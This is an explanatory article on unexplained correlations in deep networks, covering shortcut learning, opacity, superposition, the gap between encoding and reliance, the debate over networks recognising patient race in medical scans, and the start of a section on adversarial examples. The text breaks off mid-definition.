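# Unexplained correlations in deep networks and why they are hard to audit

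## How networks learn relations that nobody can name

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs other numbers, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. It calculates these in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results on. A small image classifier has about a million weights and a large language model has billions, which is too many to set by hand. Instead, a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples whose right answers people already know.

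In training, a network learns correlations, which are statistical relations between inputs and right answers. A feature is any measurable property that can carry information about the answer, whether it belongs to the input (a patch of fur) or to the network's internal state (the activity of a group of units). Often people can name the feature and see why it works, as with whiskers and cats. A correlation is unexplained when nobody can yet say what property the network uses, or why that property predicts the answer. The definition includes "yet" because some of these correlations have later turned out to have quite ordinary explanations.

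### What training rewards

Training repeats a short cycle. The program runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a single number that grows with the error in the output. For each weight, it then uses calculus to find the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next example.

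A one-layer network is enough to show what enters this calculation. Let it add up $d$ measurements, each with its own weight, into a score $s = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, and let the sign of the score be its guess at the right answer $y$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$. A standard loss for this task is $\log(1+e^{-ys})$, and its slope for the weight $w_i$ is

$$-\frac{y\,x_i}{1+e^{ys}}.$$

If all weights start at zero, the slope is $-y\,x_i/2$, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average of $y\,x_i$ over the examples. This average measures how closely measurement $i$ tracks the answer. The formula has no term for what measurement $i$ represents, or for whether a person could see it or would find it relevant. The slopes in deeper networks are more complicated but are computed from the same kinds of quantities.

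Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a dataset in which basketballs are the only orange objects. A classifier trained on it may learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it will still score well on new pictures from the same source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. All three give the same answers on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on such pictures cannot show which rule the network learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random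 guessing, which showed that it had been using location.

A shortcut is a relation that predicts well on the training data but fails when conditions change. Many shortcuts come from a confounder, a third factor that creates a correlation between the input and the answer because it is linked to both. If a hospital uses one type of scanner for its sickest patients, the scanner type correlates with the diagnosis and affects how the image looks, so a network can predict disease from traces of the machine. A shortcut is not always unexplained, since anyone can name a feature like the location of a star in an image, and an unexplained correlation is not always a shortcut, since it may hold up under every change of conditions.

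Architecture and training method both make a network more likely to learn some relations than others. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over the picture. But the relations a network is more likely to learn are those its design can easily compute, and standard training does not require the intermediate steps to make sense to a person.

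### Ten thousand weak measurements

A numerical example from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows how far a learned relation can be from anything a person would call a reason. Every case belongs to one of two classes and has 10,000 measurements. Each measurement is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. The measurements are independent within each class.

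Guessing the class from the sign of a single measurement works 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. A researcher who studied that measurement alone would need about 4,400 cases before the difference between the classes reached twice its standard error. Averaging many measurements leaves the mean at 0.03 but divides the standard deviation by the square root of their number. The average of 10,000 measurements has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero on the correct side.

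| Measurements averaged | Correct guesses | Correct guesses after a shift of 0.06 against the true class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| 100 | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The result is similar when measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). One measurement has an AUC of about 0.52, and the average of all 10,000 has an AUC of 0.99999.

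No single measurement, or handful of measurements, explains why the classifier put a certain case in the positive class. In a typical positive case, about 5,120 measurements point the right way and 4,880 point the wrong way, and deleting any one of them changes the accuracy by less than one part in a million. The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of shifting every measurement by 0.06 against the true class. The mean of the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is almost always wrong. Nobody comparing two records by eye would notice the shift, because it is tiny beside a spread of 1.

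Training arrives at such a rule immediately in this setting. Every measurement has the same average agreement with the answer, so with enough examples the first step from zero gives all 10,000 the same weight. Tsipras and colleagues made the test harder by adding one strong measurement that is right 95% of the time on its own and that small shifts cannot overturn. A classifier must still rely heavily on the weak measurements to get above 99% accuracy. They proved that when the weak measurements have slightly larger means, a standard linear method does rely on them, with over 99% accuracy on ordinary cases and under 1% on shifted ones. They also found that an ordinary linear classifier for real images of handwritten digits put weight on pixels only weakly related to the answer.

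The example favors the weak measurements by assuming that they are independent. If each pair had a correlation of just 0.01 within a class, the average of all 10,000 would be right only 62% of the time, and no other weighting would do better. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are correlated far more strongly than that. The example therefore proves that a highly accurate rule can consist entirely of imperceptible contributions, but experiments are needed to determine how much of the accuracy of real networks arises this way.

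### Four meanings of "inexplicable"

Philosophers discuss such cases as opacity. Beisbart's *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry on the subject added to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in October 2026, notes that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications give a certain output for a given input. The entry treats what opacity is, where it comes from and what interpretability is worth as separate questions. Under a widely used definition that goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything that matters for judging its results. Boge and Paul Grünke extended this idea into a scale: a process is opaque to someone who does not know all the relevant elements, essentially opaque to someone who cannot know them all, and fundamentally opaque if nobody can.

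Today's language models are opaque by Humphreys's standard. According to Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys Opacity, Reverse Engineering and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to an output while the model produces it, and they probably could not always do so afterwards. It can still be reasonable to believe the output. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its past success seems to justify confidence in its next prediction.

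A correlation may be called "inexplicable" for at least four reasons, which call for different responses. Nobody may have run the experiment that would identify the feature, in which case more research helps. The feature may be real and measurable but imperceptible to human senses, as seems to be the case when networks recognize a patient's race from an X-ray, and then a better instrument helps. A full description of the relation may exist but be too long for anyone to take in, so it has to be summarized, with some loss of accuracy. Or the relation may result only from chance events in training, in which case there is nothing further to find out.

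Suppose a lookup table pairs 50,000 photographs with labels drawn at random. The relation between pictures and labels is purely accidental, so a particular photograph is labeled "frog" only because the draw came out that way. The table is too long to memorize, but a reader can inspect any entry.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with 1.6 million weights learned the random labels perfectly but scored 9.78% on new photographs, where chance is 10%. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions agreed on the training images. On new photographs, their predictions grew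 more and more confident but disagreed with each other. Across different starting weights, a new photograph was equally likely to get any of the ten labels, so a network's starting weights explain which label it gives.

Networks that Attri and Guth trained on the true labels disagreed little on new photographs. This contrast suggests a practical check, which is to retrain the network from different starting weights. A relation that reappears was not an accident of the original starting weights, but it may still be an accident of the training sample, which only fresh data can reveal. Even a memorizing network is not quite a lookup table. Attri and Guth found that each example needed fewer repetitions when the training set was larger, even though the labels had nothing in common. They have not identified the mechanism.

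A linear model with thousands of coefficients, such as the 10,000-measurement classifier, has no hidden parts, but it is transparent in only some senses. Lipton separates three things people may mean by calling a model transparent. The first is simulatability, meaning that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. The classifier fails this test because 10,000 multiplications, at one per second, take nearly three hours. The second is decomposability, meaning that each part has an intuitive meaning. Linear models do less well here than their reputation suggests, since the coefficient for vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age. The third is algorithmic transparency, a guarantee about the training procedure. Linear models do well on this because one can prove that training reaches a unique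 solution. Lipton therefore rejects the blanket claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks.

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, attributes the opacity of a network's predictions to its size. Søgaard starts with a model that everyone finds clear, such as a small decision tree, adds one suspected property of deep networks at a time, and checks whether the model is still clear. It stays intelligible with continuous values, nonlinear steps or internal variables that have no set meaning, but not with a million branches. One objection is that a big simple model can always be examined piece by piece. Søgaard replies that when thousands of pieces each contribute a little, there is no short list of the important ones.

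That reply is right about many models, but the number of weights is a crude measure of the difficulty. A model with 10,000 equal coefficients can be described exactly as "average all the measurements and take the sign." If the coefficients all differed and followed no pattern, no such short description would exist. A relation is unmanageably long when its shortest adequate description is too long, and that length can't be determined from the size of the network.

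Human experts also make judgments they can't explain. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnea patients have all, by an unlikely coincidence, had bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses the next patient with bushy eyebrows with sleep apnea and can't say whether the eyebrows influenced her, since people's reports about their own reasons are often unreliable. The relation is perceptible and easy to state. It is accidental, because it depends on which patients she happened to see, and it is uninvestigated until someone gives her case files that differ only in the eyebrows. A network has the advantage that we can print out every step of its calculation, which we can't do for Mary. Lipton remarks that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency and only offer explanations after the fact, perhaps from a process separate from the one that made the decision.

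### A hundred features in twenty units

Even with the calculation of a moderate-sized network printed out, it is hard to go through the internal units one by one and name what each responds to. A major obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks and described it as a way for a network to simulate a larger one.

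*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in a single unit. The unit holds the value of feature A minus the value of feature B, where each is either 0 or 1. A reading of 1 means A, −1 means B, and 0 means neither. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the reading is again 0. If each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, that happens once in ten thousand inputs. Storing two features in one unit this way works only if the features are rare and the decoder is nonlinear, so that it can treat positive and negative readings separately. The best linear decoder recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are.

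Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a larger version, a network that must compress 100 features into 20 internal units and then reconstruct them. When every feature is always present, the features can't share units. As they become rarer, the network stores more features than it has units. Each stored feature corresponds to a direction in the 20-dimensional space of unit activity, and since only 20 directions can be at right angles to each other, some must overlap. According to a bound reviewed by Shi and colleagues, among 100 directions of equal length in 20 dimensions, at least one pair overlaps by 0.2 or more, where 1 is complete overlap. Reading out one feature in that pair therefore picks up at least a fifth of the other. The network can learn a threshold that suppresses a single stray signal of 0.2, but five such signals in the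 same direction add up to a full reading for a feature that is absent, just as small contributions added up across the 10,000 measurements.

A single unit may therefore respond to several unrelated features and have no sensible name. Methods such as sparse autoencoders try to separate the features. Mixed responses do not prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues show that features at right angles to each other also look mixed if their directions do not line up with the units. *Toy Models of Superposition* also says it is very unclear how much of the behavior of toy networks carries over to real ones.

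### Encoding, reliance and explanation

Finding a feature inside a network does not show that the network uses it. A network encodes a property if an observer can read the property off its internal state, and relies on the property if changing it would change the output. Suppose a network copies all 10,000 measurements into its first layer but computes its answer from only half of them. An observer could predict the class from the unused half with 98% accuracy, even though altering that half would not change the output.

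*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a gap between what can be decoded from a vision model's internal activity and what affects its answer. The models it studied count objects in a picture, which they divide into patches, each represented by a bundle of numbers. In the last layer, a probe (a small model trained to read a property from internal activity) could recover the count from the bundles for the objects, but replacing those bundles with ones from other runs did not change the answer. In the middle layers, such replacements did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar gap in brains. Scientists can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize it.

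Showing that a network relies on a feature therefore requires an intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes earlier work that removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model's behavior changed. That work found that a probe's accuracy need not match how important the information is to the model's behavior. Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels. The lowest requires only that the network's internal state carries some information about the feature. The fifth requires that intervening on the feature changes the behavior along the claimed path. The highest requires that the account correctly predicts what the network would do in situations that were not used to develop it.

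That last demand comes close to the requirement for a faithful explanation, which must describe what the network actually computed, whether or not the description sounds plausible. An explanation can easily have one of these qualities without the other. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may end up with a system that produces misleading but convincing ones. He compares this to college admissions officers who cite "leadership" when the real basis for their decisions is race or gender.

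An audit checks a stated claim about a model against evidence and a stated standard. For example, someone might claim that the star-and-moon network does not rely on location, and set a standard that its accuracy must drop by no more than one percentage point when the shapes are moved to random places. The network fails this test, and the examiner can establish that without being able to explain what any of its weights do.

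## Medical images: hidden signals and hidden confounders

Hospitals keep millions of scans alongside records of each patient's age, sex, diagnoses and self-reported race. Researchers can train a network to predict any of these from the image alone, including those no doctor would look for there. Networks could already tell men from women using photographs of the retina. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) then reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that standard networks can recognize a patient's race from X-rays and other scans. Radiologists had generally assumed that this was almost impossible.

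Gichoya and colleagues used patients' self-reported race, and they define race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one. They investigated whether networks can recognize race because diagnostic networks had been found to make unequal errors. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) found that networks wrongly declared sick patients healthy more often when the patients were Black. If a network can recognize race, it might be using race when it makes a diagnosis.

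### Race recognition, and the explanations that failed

The main experiments used three collections of chest X-rays, each with more than 220,000 images: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. Gichoya and colleagues tested each network on new patients from the collection it was trained on and then on the other two. The AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on the network's own collection and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the others, with the lowest figures for Asian patients. On chest CT, networks distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.96 on their own collection and 0.87 to 0.90 on others. On mammograms, the AUC was 0.81. Networks could also identify race from X-rays of hands and necks.

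Because the networks also succeeded at other hospitals, a quirk of one hospital's machines can't explain the results, but a difference that all the hospitals share still could. The researchers therefore tested specific explanations. In some tests they tried to predict race without any image, from traits that differ on average between racial groups. In others they altered the images, or looked only at certain patients, and checked whether the networks could still predict race.

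| Information available | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density alone | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Chest X-rays of patients with no disease finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest pixels clipped, to remove bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
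| Blurred chest X-rays | 0.64–0.72 |
| Chest X-rays with the regions marked by saliency maps covered | 0.67 or more |

Body-mass index does not explain how the networks recognized race, because it hardly predicts race by itself and the networks did about equally well within each weight group (0.92 to 0.99). Disease does not explain it either, since the networks also recognized race in patients whose X-rays showed nothing wrong. However, a network trained on images with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which fits this conclusion less well. Balancing a collection usually means discarding images, which may account for some of the drop, but the article does not examine this.

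The test for bone density is weaker than its AUC suggests. Black patients have denser bones on average, and bone is bright on an X-ray. The researchers therefore cut off all brightness above 60%, but they had no way to check whether traces of bone remained.

The argument from weak predictors also has a gap, because many weak predictors can combine into a strong one, as the 10,000 weak measurements did. If predictors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, about 170 of them, each as weak as body-mass index, are enough for an AUC of 0.95. Gichoya and colleagues tested a combination of only a handful, all taken from patients' records. They accept that many features together could be partly responsible.

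### A signal in every part of the picture

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on X-rays filtered to keep only coarse patterns, where brightness changes slowly, or only fine patterns, such as edges and texture. The networks trained on coarse patterns performed well until the images were badly degraded. Those trained on fine patterns performed well even when the images had lost all recognizable structure and the radiologists on the team could not tell that they were X-rays. Shrinking the images also had little effect at first. The AUC stayed above 0.95 down to 160 × 160 pixels, and the networks still beat chance at 4 × 4.

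The signal was also spread across the image. When the researchers divided each X-ray into a grid of nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Images of everything except the lungs worked better than images of the lungs alone, but neither matched the complete X-ray. Covering the regions that saliency maps marked as important lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

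One square alone did almost as well as all nine together, so the squares must largely repeat the same information. If they held equally strong, independent evidence and together gave an AUC of 0.98, one square would give only about 0.75 under the same assumptions as before. The overlap would not come from a cue confined to one organ, but it could come from something that affects the whole picture, such as the exposure, the software that adjusts contrast, or a property of tissue throughout the chest.

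Gichoya and colleagues found no sign that differences in equipment explained how the networks recognized race. Networks trained on images from a single type of machine, or a single hospital location, still recognized it. Performance fell on digitized copies of the X-rays but stayed above chance. The one conflicting result they discuss comes from Jabbour and colleagues, who got an AUC of 0.66 on the X-rays of 1,296 patients at another institution. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the way that network was trained accounts for the discrepancy, but they could not check without the images.

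### Brightness, machine settings and bone

Several later studies looked for the signal in the same kind of scan. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether a model needs anatomical information to recognize race. For each of 298,827 chest X-rays, they counted the pixels of each shade of gray and discarded their positions, so scrambling an X-ray would not change its counts. A method based on decision trees reached an AUC of 0.77 from the counts alone, and a small neural network reached 0.69.

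Part of the signal is therefore much simpler than expected. It must lie in how the shades are distributed rather than in overall brightness, because Gichoya and colleagues had found that average pixel values for different tissues did no better than chance (AUC 0.50). But an AUC of 0.77 corresponds to a little under half the separation between groups that 0.95 does, so the counts leave much of the signal unexplained. The counts alone also can't show why the groups differ, because the mix of grays in an X-ray depends on the patient's body, the radiation dose and the software that prepares the image for viewing.

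Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, pointed to how hospitals take the images as an explanation. One factor is the view, or the direction in which the beam crosses the chest. It usually enters from the front when a portable machine is used for a patient in bed, and from behind when the patient can stand. Sutariya and Petersen describe view position as one of the major contributors Lotter identified. Lotter also found that correcting for these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, so this explanation has the clearest practical use.

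*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that the front-to-back view made up 75.9% of the X-rays of White patients and 68.9% of those of Black patients. Hospitals evidently do not take X-rays in the same way regardless of race, although Gichoya and colleagues had presumed that they did for two of their collections. Still, a difference of seven percentage points makes the view a weak clue to race. A network that recognized the view perfectly, and nothing else, would have an AUC of 0.535 for telling these two groups apart, so other settings would have to contribute far more.

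The same study used artificially altered X-rays to find out what raises or lowers a network's estimate that a patient is Black, and a panel of experts described the differences. As the estimate rose, the bones stood out more, the collarbones sat lower relative to the tops of the lungs, and the upper lungs looked smaller. A person can see these features once someone points them out. But they are not necessarily anatomical differences, because the position of the collarbones in an X-ray also depends on posture and the angle of the beam. The panel warned that the findings might be confounded and might reflect social conditions. The networks also still reached 0.94 to 0.96 after the brightest pixels were clipped, so bone cannot be essential if the clipping removed most of it.

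*RadDiff* (2026) presents a system that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in ordinary language. Based on the system's comparison of X-rays from White and Asian patients, the article concludes that non-biological confounders are largely responsible for race recognition. This conclusion is stronger than the method can support, because a description of how two sets of images differ only suggests which differences to test by intervention.

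### What heart scans show about confounding

Two other studies often come up in this debate, but they concern heart scans. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on ultrasound videos from Stanford and from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The networks trained at Stanford predicted sex well, with an AUC of 0.93 on Stanford videos and 0.85 on Cedars-Sinai videos. They predicted race much less well, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.74 on Stanford videos and 0.63 to 0.71 on Cedars-Sinai videos.

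Duffy and colleagues then created confounding on purpose by building training sets in which race and sex were linked to different degrees. At one extreme, half the patients in every racial group were men. At the other, all the White patients were men and all other patients were women, so a network could get race right by recognizing sex. They did the same with age, dividing patients at 65. Across these settings, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, and the highest value was about the same as the AUC for sex or age itself. Linking race to sex or age in the training data barely changed how well networks recognized sex or age, so there was little sign of a separate racial signal to exploit in this type of scan.

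The experiment proves that a confounder can produce a high AUC for race, but not that one did so in chest X-rays, and Duffy and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Sex, at least, is too weakly linked to race in the X-ray collections to produce a high AUC. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that women account for 60% of the MIMIC-CXR images of Black patients and 43% of those of White patients. A network that recognized sex perfectly and guessed race from it would have an AUC of 0.585. *Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023) argues that confounders explain race recognition in chest X-rays as well, but they would have to be more strongly linked to race than sex is, or far more numerous.

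The other heart study, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025), used MRI. It compared 218 Black and 218 White volunteers, matched for age and sex and all scanned at one British site. It measured accuracy instead of AUC, with 50% as chance. A network classified race with 95.9% accuracy from the full image and 55.4% after the researchers cropped it tightly around the heart. When they blurred only the heart, accuracy was still 91.3%. Most of the signal therefore lay outside the heart, and Lee and colleagues think body fat is a likely source.

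Two details weaken the case for fat as the explanation. When the researchers also matched the volunteers for body-mass index, accuracy fell to 55.4%, but the original groups differed in body-mass index by only about a third of a standard deviation, enough to guess correctly about 57% of the time. It is hard to see how removing such a small difference could eliminate an accuracy of 96%, unless the matched sample was much smaller or differed in some other way. The White volunteers had also been scanned in earlier years. Imaging artifacts can change with the scanning protocol, and in half the pictures the regions that most influenced the network were artifacts. Lee and colleagues repeated their heart-outlining work with volunteers matched by year and found no difference, but they do not report doing so for race recognition.

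Cropping the MRI images almost eliminated the signal, whereas a model could usually still find the signal in a ninth of a chest X-ray. Fat under the skin might explain the MRI signal but not the X-ray one.

### Predicting beer from knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) tested what can be concluded from a good AUC. They trained a small standard network on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project, to pick out patients who avoid beer and patients who avoid refried beans. Medical Independent (2025) quotes them as saying that networks "should not be able to do" these things. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

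Nobody thinks that eating beans leaves a mark on the knee, but confounders can easily produce such numbers. Imagine two clinics of equal size with different X-ray machines, where 80% of the patients at one clinic avoid beer and 35% at the other. A network that learned only to recognize the machine would predict beer avoidance with an AUC of 0.73. Real data contain many such confounders at once. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

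An AUC well above 0.5 on new patients shows that images and labels are related in that dataset, but not whether the relation depends on the patient's body, the machine or the reasons the patient came to that clinic. The beer result has a higher AUC than the 0.69 that Burns and colleagues' small network got for race from pixel counts, so the size of an AUC doesn't show whether the relation makes medical sense. The evidence for race recognition is much stronger, because it still worked when transferred between hospitals in three cities. That makes an accident of one dataset very unlikely, but it would not expose a confounder that American hospitals share.

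### Encoding race without relying on it

Researchers trained these networks to recognize race. The medical risk depends on whether a network trained to diagnose disease also uses race without being trained to. Gichoya and colleagues tested for this with a probe: they froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new last layer to predict race. The new layer succeeded, which they took as a warning that diagnostic networks may use race.

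Glocker and colleagues explain why the test cannot show this. Suppose a network represents colored shapes with two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The color depends on whether $x_1 + x_2$ is positive, and the shape depends on whether $x_1 - x_2$ is positive. A network trained only on color needs both numbers, and a new last layer can use them to identify the shape perfectly, even though shape plays no part in the network's decisions about color.

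They then ran the test on networks that could not have learned about race from diagnosing patients. The AUCs below are listed separately for White, Asian and Black patients in the CheXpert collection.

| What the frozen network had learned from | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays of all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| Chest X-rays of White patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
| Everyday photographs, no medical images | 0.77–0.79 |
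| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67–0.75 |

A network that had never processed an X-ray passed the test as well as one trained to diagnose disease. The information is in the images, and almost any detailed representation of an image retains some of it. A positive result therefore shows that a network encodes the information, but not that it relies on it.

Glocker and colleagues also found that their network wrongly cleared 23% of sick Black patients and 20% of sick White patients in CheXpert. When they redrew the test set so that the racial groups had the same ages and rates of disease, the figure was 20% for both, so that disparity came from the make-up of the test set. The network also detected fluid around the lungs in 77% of White patients who had it but only 71% of Black patients, and redrawing the test set did not change this gap. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the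 network used race to reach its answers, and they point to systematic mistakes in the original diagnoses as another possible cause.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR with different methods and settings. They grant that a network can encode demographic information without using it, but they found that networks with stronger encoding tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race when the task was detecting fluid around the lungs, and 0.82 for age when the task was clearing patients as healthy. They conclude that networks do use demographic shortcuts.

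The correlation is good evidence that encoding race is a warning sign, but it comes from comparing different networks. Settings that make a network encode more about race may also change how it learns disease. Yang and colleagues showed that training methods designed to remove shortcuts could shrink the gaps without much loss of accuracy. But these methods also alter the whole network, and fairness at one hospital often didn't carry over to others.

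Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, intervened more directly. They passed 230,697 chest X-rays through each of six foundation models (large networks trained once on broad data and reused for many tasks) and recorded each model's internal description of every image as a list of numbers. For a trait such as race, they fitted a linear formula that predicts each number from the trait and subtracted the prediction, which removes the average difference between groups. They then retrained a simple diagnostic layer on what was left and measured how much its AUC dropped.

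| Trait | AUC for reading the trait | Average loss in diagnostic AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The models encoded sex most strongly, but removing that information barely reduced their performance. Information about heart failure was harder to decode, and removing it reduced performance at least ten times as much. The strength of a trait's correlation with the disease in the hospital's records best predicted the drop in performance, explaining about half of the variation.

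These results clearly show that a network can encode race without needing it for diagnosis, but not that race plays no part in diagnosis. The procedure removes only linear information, and a small nonlinear network could still predict race from the cleaned descriptions with an AUC of 0.91. Retraining also lets the diagnostic layer replace the lost information with something correlated, so a small drop in performance means that race was dispensable, not that the original layer did not use it. Overall AUC can also easily miss this kind of harm. A network could use race to shift a whole group's scores slightly, which would change who gets a diagnosis at a fixed cutoff but hardly affect the ranking of patients. Yang and colleagues measured errors at a cutoff, so the two studies conflict less than it first appears.

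Removing race also did not make the models perform more evenly across racial groups. The gap between the highest and lowest AUC among four racial groups, measured for each disease, averaged 0.071 before the removal and 0.070 after. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure and irregular heartbeat instead, the average gap grew to 0.079. Some of this gap may be noise from the smaller groups, since the four groups had nearly the same AUC when averaged over all the diseases.

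Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tried to remove the racial signal from the images before training. They trained diagnostic networks on MIMIC-CXR and used the same frozen-network test to measure how well race could be predicted from them. On MIMIC-CXR, no method made any real difference. On CheXpert, which the networks had not seen in training, blacking out everything outside the lungs and their borders lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.566, and cropping to a box around the lungs lowered it to 0.593. Blacking out also lowered the diagnostic AUC from 0.742 to 0.696, while cropping barely lowered it (0.738).

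Blacking out removed the most racial information, but it made diagnosis worse and did not reduce the disparity between racial groups. The average difference in diagnostic AUC between groups was 0.078 without preprocessing, 0.079 with blacking out and 0.068 with cropping. Judging the methods only by how much racial information they removed would have favored blacking out, even though cropping left a smaller disparity.

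### What remains unexplained

Nobody has yet identified a property of chest X-rays that accounts for an AUC above 0.95. Pixel counts reach 0.77, and the view is a weak clue. Bone, collarbones and lung shape are plausible contributors, but networks still succeeded when trained on images reduced to their finest patterns, where a radiologist can't recognize any of these features. Machine settings are a serious candidate because they affect the whole image. Recognition still works within a single type of machine, which is evidence against this explanation, but two patients on the same machine can get different doses and processing.

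It is also unclear whether networks use one signal or several. They can identify race from images of hands, necks, breasts and chests, but they do so poorly from heart ultrasound, and in heart MRI the heart itself reveals almost nothing about race. A common cause, such as image processing, would have to explain these differences. Separate causes in each type of scan would explain them easily, but then the networks' success across so many types of scan would be partly a coincidence.

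Conventional experiments could show whether the signal comes from the body or the machine. Gichoya and colleagues suggest separating the signals before the image is reconstructed and processing software alters them. Another approach is to scan volunteers of different races with the same machine, view, dose and software, and see how much of the AUC remains. If most of it disappeared, the hidden signal would be an ordinary confounder. If it stayed, the images would contain something about the body itself that radiologists have not noticed in more than a century.

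## Image patterns that predict well but that people cannot see

Nobody has separated the signal for race from the rest of a chest X-ray. With everyday photographs, however, researchers have built training sets in which almost the only thing that matches the label is a change too faint to see, and have measured how much a network learns from them. The method relies on a weakness of image classifiers called adversarial examples.

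An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that people notice no difference, but a network now gets it wrong. An attacker usually makes one with the same calculation used in training, but changes the pixels instead of the weights. The attacker computes how each pixel affects the loss for a chosen wrong answer and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that makes this answer more likely. The attacker repeats this many times, keeping the total change within a set limit. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a standard network that classified 94.1% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. An attack that could change each color value by up to 3 steps on a scale from 0 to 255 reduced its accuracy to 3.7%.

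Adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool one network, often fool others too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class, and that networks use them because training rewards anything that predicts. On this account, an attack overwrites those patterns, and it transfers because networks trained on similar photographs find similar patterns. Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as defects caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

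### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes. Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its label, either $+1$ or $-1$. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image into a single number, scaled so that over all images it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is $\rho$-useful, for some positive number $\rho$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ \ge\ \rho.$$

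Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over images and labels drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so the average measures how well they agree. It is 0 if they are unrelated and can't exceed 1. The feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some positive $\gamma$, if
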